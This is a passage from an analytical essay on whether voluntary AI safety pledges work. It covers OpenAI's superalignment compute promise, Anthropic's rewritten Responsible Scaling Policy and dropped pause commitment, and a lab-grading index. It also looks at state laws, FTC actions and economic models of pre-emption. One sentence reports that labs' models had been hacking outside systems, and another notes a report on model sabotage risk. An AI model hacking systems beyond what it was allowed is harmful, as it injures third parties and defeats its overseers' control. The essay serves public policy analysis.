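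Google was also late with the public report on that model. In the White House commitments it had promised to publish reports on all significant new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no model card. A Google manager told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, after journalists and researchers had complained. That was about two months before general availability, and so earlier than the company had said. The commitment had no deadline, so Google could argue that it was never late, but critics who wanted the card sooner could point to a signed promise. This is modest evidence for Wildeford's view that such promises work through reputation when outsiders are monitoring them.

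xAI had agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. On 10 February 2025, as the summit opened, it published a draft that applied only to future models it had not yet begun to develop, and it promised a revised version within three months. TechCrunch noted in May that the company had let the date pass without acknowledging it. The final version appeared on 20 August, 102 days late. The summit deadline probably explains why xAI published a draft that week, since nothing else about the document suggests that it was ready. The deadline xAI had set for itself, with no summit attached, had much less effect.

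### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team to research how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Computing power was scarce, and OpenAI could not use the team's chips to train or sell a product.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more compute. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after founding it. The company told Bloomberg it was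 integrating the group more deeply into its other research.

Unlike most safety pledges, the promise contained a number, but the number was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. It might have had to give the team 20,000 chips for all four years, or spread that amount of computing over the four years, which would mean 5,000 chips at a time. Under either reading, the promise would get easier to keep as OpenAI grew. If its total supply rose tenfold, even 20,000 chips would be only 2% of the total. OpenAI's computing supply did grow quickly, so the shortage of chips is only a partial excuse.

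OpenAI's promise is unlikely to have merely described what the company already did, since OpenAI broke it by putting other uses of its chips first. The team did not get the share of chips it was promised, but the promise may still have had some effect. The team published research and helped fund outside researchers before it closed, and OpenAI might have spent even less on this work without the announcement. Nobody outside the company could check the team's share while the team existed, so the public learned of the shortfall only when people left.

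### Rewritten before the test

A lab that can rewrite a promise will keep it only while keeping it is less trouble than rewriting it. Rewriting brings bad publicity and lost trust, and it needs whatever approval the company requires. A rewrite is therefore evidence that somebody at the lab felt constrained by the old text and that the constraint was weak enough to remove.

Labs can easily make small changes to their own commitments. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its RSP and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline led to rushed testing. That explanation may well be right, but an outsider could still see this as a lab missing a deadline and then doubling the time allowed.

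Anthropic made a more substantial promise about its AI Safety Levels. Its first RSP, from September 2023, committed it to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would never be building models it had no plan for. It launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having done so, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic had recorded the change in its log on 31 March, explaining that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels. By then it had described the abilities that would call for ASL-4, but about the safeguards it said only that it planned "to add more information" later, so it had kept roughly half of the original promise.

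The next rewrite came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the same launch, when Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect model weights from theft by its own employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) added a footnote that excluded even staff who had no standing access to the systems that process the weights but could request it temporarily. Anthropic argued that this made little difference to the risk because few employees were capable of a theft, and an amateur would be more likely to get help with a weapon through a widely shared jailbreak than through stolen weights.

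Critics replied that the people who can request access might include a large share of the technical staff. Hackers also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop a dishonest employee may also struggle to stop a criminal gang using an employee's login. The timing made some critics suspect that Anthropic's defences met the new standard but not the old one. Anthropic could have complied throughout, for example by using temporary measures it didn't want to keep, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

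Karnofsky has since acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic probably meets the lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data, the most distinctive of its new controls. If so, the rewritten promise required very little beyond what the company would have had anyway.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In the version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI said it wanted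 to be able to respond to changed conditions.

These conditions would make it awkward for OpenAI to back away from its promise quietly, but OpenAI itself judges whether each one holds. The clause also weakens the original promise, since a rival's release is exactly when keeping it would hurt OpenAI most.

### The old promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause was the most demanding that any leading lab had made. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company committed to stop scaling up its models, or to delay their release, whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent.

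In October 2024, Anthropic added a much wider exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the extra risk from its models would be small. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

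Outside that exception, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the rules let Anthropic use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause the training of any new model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely, and it has never announced a pause under these rules.

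The most demanding requirements of the old policy had not yet applied. Under that policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have required, at a minimum, protection against theft by governments. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years, and that he knew of no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, possibly for years. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had concluded that its highest security level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

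Anthropic's models were already close to a lower threshold. The old RSP required Anthropic to make a written case that it had controlled the risks of misaligned AI once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised a few months before. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include this threshold.

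### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, divided Anthropic's safeguards into those it will maintain whatever its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes the ASL-3 protections it already had. Security against governments moved to the second group, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

The policy still contains promises to delay, but they now depend on what rivals do. They also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. The table compares what the company had promised to do if it could not make such a model safe enough.

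| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival | Pause | Delay until it has a strong safety case or loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | Pause, or lower the requirements and admit the danger publicly | No promise to delay |

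The last row describes the situation most people expect the industry to be in. The other two also require "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the company will often lack enough information to know whether they apply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

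In return, Anthropic took on three new duties:

- **Risk Reports:** Every three to six months it must publish an assessment of the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in the company's governance, must both approve the report.
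- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap:** This is a public list of safety goals, such as finding flaws in its own safeguards better than hundreds of outside bounty hunters can. Anthropic grades its own progress, and the goals are not "hard commitments".
- **External review:** Independent experts must examine a Risk Report and publish their comments if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

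The external review could matter a great deal, because reviewers would see the unredacted report and could not have a financial interest in the company. But the policy requires it only for "highly capable" models, and that threshold is very high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if computing and better methods together normally improve models ninefold in a year, they would have to improve them 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic says it is already running trial reviews that the policy does not require.

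Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review and must approve the reviewers, and the company must disclose where it has cut a public report. Others loosened it. The uncut Risk Reports now have to go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The company also clarified that the research threshold is not met if AI tools are only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be far slower without them. Version 3.1 added a reminder that Anthropic remains free to pause in circumstances the policy does not cover, but this was true of every version and does not commit the company to pausing.

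### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer pauses development to build safeguards while the others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its influence and ability to study the most advanced models.

Suppose, for illustration, that five labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with their next model. The total risk is 9.6%. If one lab pauses, it falls to 7.8%. But if the pause lets a careless rival take the lead, and this doubles the rival's own risk to 4%, the total returns to 9.6% and the pause has not reduced it. If all five labs paused, the risk would fall to zero.

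The argument's weakness is that all five labs can use it. Each can truthfully say that most of the risk comes from the other four, and if they all act on that, none of them stops. The argument also depends on a pause making rivals more dangerous. If it doesn't, one lab's pause removes almost a fifth of the risk.

Anthropic gives two reasons why it no longer expects governments to solve the problem soon. First, it had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would produce clear evidence of danger to take to other companies and legislators, but it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not rule out a high risk, but the results were not enough to prove one. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness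 and growth.

Karnofsky goes further than the company and doubts that the race is a coordination problem at all, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also expects that a lab that paused in the zone of ambiguity would seem to be raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have pushed others to act. Much of the disagreement over version 3.0 is about how others would respond to a pause, and no leading lab has ever paused for long enough to settle it. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should be lobbying harder for stronger rules than it has.

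### When a threshold is too expensive to admit

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made honest assessments harder. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow its work, with little visible benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

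When a promise relies on a lab to judge its own models, harsher consequences for crossing a line give the lab a stronger motive to overlook a crossing. A demanding promise can therefore make the lab's published risk assessments less reliable for everyone who uses them. Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more candid because a bad one triggers no automatic penalty.

Anthropic could have dealt with this without removing the penalty, by letting somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, much as outside auditors check a company's accounts. Karnofsky and Anthropic reply that no well-established organisations exist to do this kind of review. Williams and Freund accept this may be true, but say Anthropic could help create them by promising to use them. They also point out that most of the new system relies on Anthropic's own reporting. The company sets its own goals, grades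 its own progress and decides what to leave out.

Some pressure remains, because managers would still prefer to report a low risk. If the lab reports a high absolute risk and justifies going ahead on the grounds that rivals are just as dangerous, it needs approval from the board and the trust, and the report would make headlines.

### People who had relied on the promise

Many people had understood the old RSP as a binding promise. Some critics say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people chose to work there, or dropped their objections to the company, partly for that reason. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the text, but these critics argue that a promise the company can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient was never the commitment they had heard described. Some of them object to having been asked to rely on the policy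 even though they think it was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it.

Karnofsky agrees that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He says that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped design such policies. METR had suggested an exception for careless rivals from the start. He would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known that people would treat later changes as dishonourable. He thinks the new policy is better because staff will work harder towards a difficult but achievable goal than towards one nobody believes in.

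Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could have openly dropped the promise and offered something else. They prefer the last option, and they value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models that the public never sees. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though less so than others fear, because they had always doubted that it would pause.

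If that doubt is justified and Anthropic would never have paused, removing the promise changed only what outsiders believed. The promise may still have affected what teams did, since they worked hard on ASL-3 partly to keep a pause from ever coming up. But if Karnofsky is right that they were motivated mostly by embarrassment and pressure from managers, the Roadmap can motivate them in the same way. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made the replacement firmer without giving up much, for example by promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain level.

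The promise Anthropic made at Seoul still applied after it rewrote its own policy. It had agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and the Seoul text makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so a lab can raise them and go ahead without technically breaking the promise.

### The retreat at four labs

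Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. One reviewer cited OpenAI's clause about rivals. Google DeepMind had written in its first framework, in May 2024, that it would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready. The reviewers judged that it had since effectively voided this promise.

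The index covers nine companies. Seven outside experts graded them on 37 indicators, using public documents up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
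| Mistral | F | F |

These grades measure adequacy, so they can't show whether a promise changed anything. Anthropic, for example, ranked first for its framework just after removing the promise that had made the framework famous. The panel also leans towards the institute's views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. These problems don't much affect the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new texts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks and see that the promises weakened.

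One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the dates support only part of this. OpenAI added its clause ten months before version 3.0, so it can't have been copying that version. It may have been following the very similar exception that Anthropic adopted in October 2024. Version 3.0 could still make later retreats easier, because a lab that would look reckless dropping a promise alone can call the change realistic once the industry's most cautious member has done the same. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will drop their promises too, without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

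California law may also encourage large developers to weaken their safety frameworks, because the state can now fine them for breaking their own frameworks but does not stop them from writing weaker ones.

### Promises that nothing has tested

Most of what labs now promise about pausing has not yet required them to give anything up. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in the first half of 2026 that they want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute notes that each of these statements depends on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. No company offered to go first or defined what would trigger or end a pause, so a lab could make such a statement even if it would never stop.

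Anthropic's new Roadmap has had only an easy test. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after publishing it, the company had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A lab chooses goals like these because it expects to reach them, and it may have planned the work already.

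A harder test will come when a goal on the Roadmap conflicts with a launch. Anthropic has said that it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to reach it, and that it will keep old versions of the Roadmap online. If the company delays a product to finish a security project on the Roadmap, that will be better evidence for the new policy than any number of goals met on time. If it removes the project instead, anyone will be able to see the change by comparing the two versions.

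## Effects on other labs and on the law

Even if Anthropic would have done everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without writing it down, the written policy could still have mattered. Other labs might have copied it, legislators might have turned it into a bill, or a regulator might have held Anthropic to it. A pledge can also do harm without changing the lab that made it, for example by persuading legislators that they don't need a law.

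### Imitation between labs

Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. One lab's promise can put pressure on the others because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it is evidence against the claim that such a promise is impractical. The other labs also have less work to do because they can start from an existing document.

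All three documents share a central idea, but OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's structure. Anthropic defined safety levels like those that biology laboratories use for dangerous germs, while OpenAI rated each kind of risk from low to critical. Google DeepMind acknowledged a wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling", which resembles the name of Anthropic's policy but was also the British government's term.

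OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have got the idea for their safety policies from somebody other than Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was pitching such policies to labs in 2023. British officials also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit that November, and OpenAI announced in the week before the summit that it was writing one. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Both labs surely knew about Anthropic's RSP, but the summits explain the timing at least as well as imitation does.

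Government pressure better explains the later frameworks. Wildeford describes Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all releasing theirs around the Paris summit of February 2025, the deadline set in Seoul. They had nearly 17 months to copy Anthropic but did so only when their commitment came due.

However, companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds, safeguards and a point at which they would stop, all of which were already in the RSP. Officials probably found it easier to ask sixteen companies for a document that a few already had. The RSP could therefore have influenced Meta's framework through the Seoul commitments, even if nobody at Meta had read the RSP. Officials might have got the same idea from METR's proposal, but it would not have given them an example of a company that had tried it.

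Labs can copy weaker promises too. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their own risk against their competitors', and warn that this could weaken standards collectively. Suppose one lab relaxes a safeguard because a rival's model is slightly riskier, and the rival then does the same in response. Each change looks small compared with the other lab's last one, but nothing limits how far the safeguards can weaken over repeated rounds.

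### From safety frameworks to statutes

Wildeford argues that trying a practice voluntarily gives legislators evidence that a rule would work. Airlines, for instance, adopted safety standards through their industry associations before American regulators required such standards.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB-1047, which would have required written safety protocols from developers of the largest models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would also have created new liability for harm and required developers to include a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" but wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice,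 and a year later signed a lighter bill, SB-53.

The sponsors of the new laws linked them to the labs' promises. Senator Wiener wrote SB-53, and his office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. In New York, Assembly Member Alex Bores defended the RAISE Act on television by saying that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported. Anthropic, as one of the labs, made a similar case when it backed SB-53, pointing to its RSP and its reports on new models as things it already did, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

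These statements are weaker evidence than they look. A sponsor under attack from industry has good reason to say a bill merely restates what companies have promised, because that makes it sound like a small burden. Bores also cited another precedent, New York's minimum standards for cybersecurity, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, where he complained that labs had failed to meet their voluntary commitments. By that argument, legislators acted partly because the pledges had not worked. Bores and the bill's Senate sponsor later cited Europe's new AI rules as proof that the RAISE Act was feasible (New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*).

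The form of the laws is better evidence. SB-53 requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety framework. The EU's Code of Practice also asks signatories for a framework, but it sets criteria the framework must meet. A legislature could have chosen many other designs, such as licensing or a list of compulsory tests. California seems unlikely to have chosen this one if no lab had published a framework.

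The labs' pledges therefore probably influenced what these laws require more than whether legislators passed them. California's legislature had already passed SB-1047, so the state was ready to regulate. The pledges may even have weakened the eventual law by giving legislators a convenient model. Karnofsky, who helped design the first such policies, hoped they would become a minimum standard for regulation. He has since observed that policymakers care a lot about whether a practice would slow the industry, which makes it much easier to require what labs already do.

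SB-53 inherited a weakness from the voluntary frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their own commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough". Even so, it turned a promise that some labs had made into a legal duty. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this duty applies to five to eight companies.

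Legislators can also require more than is common practice at the labs. In 2026 Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside safety auditors. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling's team examined had scored zero even for internal audit.

### When a promise becomes a deceptive statement

A pledge can also gain legal force without a new law, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes the test as whether a company made a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means that it could affect what people choose to buy or do.

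A lab might advertise that outside experts test every model before release, and a family might pay for a subscription partly for that reason. If the lab had skipped the tests, its statement would be false, and the FTC could act even though the lab had never been obliged to test anything. The FTC has used this power since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which were often voluntary too. A promise about the future is harder to challenge. If a lab sincerely promised tests in 2023 and changed its mind in 2025, that is not obviously deception unless it left the promise on its website.

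The FTC has also brought at least one case over a safety claim about AI. It alleged that NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, had falsely claimed its AI filtered out bullying. NGL agreed in 2024 to pay $5 million. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) describes the case and counts more than a dozen AI-related actions since late 2024.

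The FTC has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading labs, since the summer of 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 14 October it sent each company demands of more than 50 pages (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials, which would let officials compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

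The labs' models had been hacking outside systems, and after one such incident the Alabama Attorney General opened an inquiry into OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The hacking would probably have led to investigations regardless of what the labs had promised. The FTC has not said whether it is examining any safety pledge.

In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, the state accuses OpenAI of breaking a safety promise by giving its superalignment team only 1% to 2% of its computing power instead of the promised 20%, mostly on its oldest and worst chips. (The complaint wrongly dates the promise to 2022.) The state uses this accusation mainly to portray Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as dishonest. Its case depends much more on advertisements that presented ChatGPT as reliable and as safe for teenagers. It would be difficult to show that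 a parent chose ChatGPT because of how much computing power a research team had.

Labs that never made a safety commitment could still be liable for negligence, since courts often judge a company by what similar companies do. Wildeford cites van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who argue that courts could already hold a lab liable for carelessly developing a model that creates a destructive computer worm, or for failing to take reasonable precautions against misuse.

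### Why liability may lead labs to promise less

If a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit, a lab can protect itself by keeping its promises or making fewer of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a promise to have outsiders test every model brings a lab goodwill worth $5 million a year, and that the lab has a 10% chance of breaking that promise.

- **Breaking the promise costs $1 million:** The expected cost is $100,000, so the lab makes the promise and doesn't worry much about it.
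- **Breaking it costs $100 million, and $3 million of extra work would cut the chance to 1%:** The lab makes the promise and does the work, for a total expected cost of $4 million. The law has made the promise more effective.
- **Breaking it costs $100 million, and the extra work would cost $6 million:** The lab is better off without the promise. It might promise something easier, such as the testing it already does.

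Liability therefore tends to make promises more reliable but less ambitious, because a cautious lawyer will approve a description of what the company already does much more readily than a promise to do something difficult. Compliance would rise, but the commitments could change companies' behavior less.

Karnofsky had been pushing Anthropic to remove its promise to pause since well before California passed SB-53, but the law may also have played a part, since the removal came about a year into his push and less than two months after the law took effect. Competition is another explanation. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. OpenAI's decision to write a separate document for its legal duties is a clearer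 sign of the law's influence. The separate document may let OpenAI keep more ambitious promises in its Preparedness Framework without risking fines under SB-53, although consumer law could still apply to those promises.

Legislators can make weakening a promise more awkward. The RAISE Act, for instance, will require developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of changing their safety plans, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

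### Volunteering just enough to stop a law

The most serious charge against voluntary pledges is pre-emption, which means using a pledge to delay, weaken or prevent a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of how this works for pollution. In simplified form it has three steps:

1. A company decides how much to clean up voluntarily.
2. The public sees this and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, because people have to organise, raise money and lobby.
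3. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. If they don't, the company does only what it volunteered.

The company can work out in advance what the public will do. It doesn't have to match the law it fears. It only has to volunteer enough that the remaining benefit of a law is no greater than the cost of campaigning for one:

**Value of the law − value of the voluntary action ≤ cost of campaigning**

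Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. If the company does nothing voluntarily, the public campaigns and ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. If the company volunteers safeguards worth 6, a campaign would gain the public only another 4, which is what it would cost, so the public has no reason to campaign. The company avoids the last 4 units of safeguards and the cost of lobbying. It would have to volunteer 9 if campaigning cost only 1, and nothing if campaigning cost 12, because a campaign would then cost more than the law is worth.

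In this example the public gets weaker safeguards than the law would have provided but is no worse off, because it saves the cost of the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation benefits both sides once the costs of influencing policy are included. The company keeps campaigners out of politics by giving them part of what they want, whereas it would normally keep a competitor out of its market by making entry less rewarding.

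They also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership in conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that growing membership led firms to cut their releases. This fits the theory, but firms might also have been responding to customers and employees who cared about the environment.

The public can do much worse if the company breaks its promise once the threat has passed. Suppose the company promises 6 and delivers 2. A new campaign could gain the public 8, but if legislators have turned to other issues and campaigning now costs 9, nobody will start one, leaving the public with 2 instead of 6. The public can also lose if campaigners overestimate what a vague pledge is worth. Both dangers are greater for AI than for toxic chemicals, because American factories had to report their emissions by law, while labs can rewrite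 their promises.

A pledge might also exist because a law was never possible. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers schemes in which a government offers companies modest help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. He suggests these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition blocks stronger ones. In that case the pledge does not prevent a law, and even a small effect is a gain. The White House commitments of 2023 resemble such a scheme, since the signers got publicity from the government and faced no penalties.

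### Pledges in the fight over AI bills

If the 2023 pledges were meant to prevent laws, they mostly failed outside Congress. President Biden signed an executive order on AI just over three months after the first companies made their pledges, and three states have since passed AI safety laws. Newsom's veto of SB-1047 did stop a strong bill after labs had made their promises, but the objection quoted from the veto message was about the evidence behind the bill, not whether the labs' promises were enough.

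Supporters of the state bills cited the labs' voluntary pledges more often than opponents did. Opponents mostly used other arguments. TechRepublic reports that an industry-backed political group warned that state regulation would stifle innovation, create a patchwork of state laws and help China take the lead in AI. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, predicted that SB-53 would "chill" entrepreneurship. The venture capital firm a16z circulated a memo against the RAISE Act, according to *RTFB the RAISE Act*, but a16z had not signed the labs' pledges.

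OpenAI came closer to using a voluntary agreement as a substitute for a law. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom, asking California to treat a lab as complying with state requirements if it had signed either of two voluntary agreements, the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature passed SB-53 the next month anyway. The timing was more suspicious on 29 September 2026, when opponents blocked an AI bill in the US Senate and six companies signed the White House accord.

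The simple model doesn't explain why some labs have asked for laws. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five companies that all signed the White House commitments in July 2023.

| Company | What it wants from government |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency that can test models and block dangerous releases |
| Microsoft | Licences for deploying highly capable models (proposed in 2023) |
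| Google | An industry-funded body, under government supervision, to which labs certify their own models |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, without saying whether it could stop a release |
| Meta | No review before release, but early government access to partly trained models |

The model treats an industry as a single company, but labs compete with one another. A lab that already pays for safeguards may gain from a law that makes its rivals pay too. Anthropic argued that SB-53 would stop competitors from dropping their safety commitments to get ahead. Self-interest of this kind would lead a lab to support a law rather than try to pre-empt it.

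A lab's support for a law doesn't rule out pre-emption either, since the lab might back a mild bill to prevent a harsh one. Silence is even weaker evidence, because a company can let a lobby group make an unpopular argument for it. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose SB-53, but lobby groups did. Meta was also planning to launch two political funds to support AI-friendly candidates.

Legislators who want a pledge can at least make clear that it won't replace a law. In 2026 the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws urged labs to reach an independently verified agreement immediately, but stressed that it would not replace state, federal or international action (Senator Wiener's office).

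### Adding these effects without counting a law twice

The comparison used to judge a pledge's direct effect can also cover its effect on the law if each side includes the chance that a law passes. The figures in this table are invented.

| | With the pledge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a law passes | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Chance of the practice if it passes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of the practice if it doesn't | 0.55 | 0.40 |
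| Overall chance of the practice | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The overall figure with the pledge is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.75. The same calculation without the pledge gives 0.62, so the total effect is 0.13. Of this, 0.075 comes from labs that follow the pledge when there is no law, and 0.055 comes from the pledge making a law more likely.

Suppose the law passes and labs adopt the practice. Most of the rise from 0.40 to 0.95 is due to the law, which had a 0.40 chance of passing without any pledge. The pledge deserves credit only for the 0.10 it added to that chance.

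A pledge that pre-empts a law can make the practice less likely overall. If the pledge cut the chance of a law from 0.40 to 0.10, the overall chance of the practice would be 0.59, slightly lower than with no pledge. Labs would still follow the pledge more often than they would have adopted the practice without a pledge or a law, so someone who studied only their conduct would conclude that the pledge had worked.

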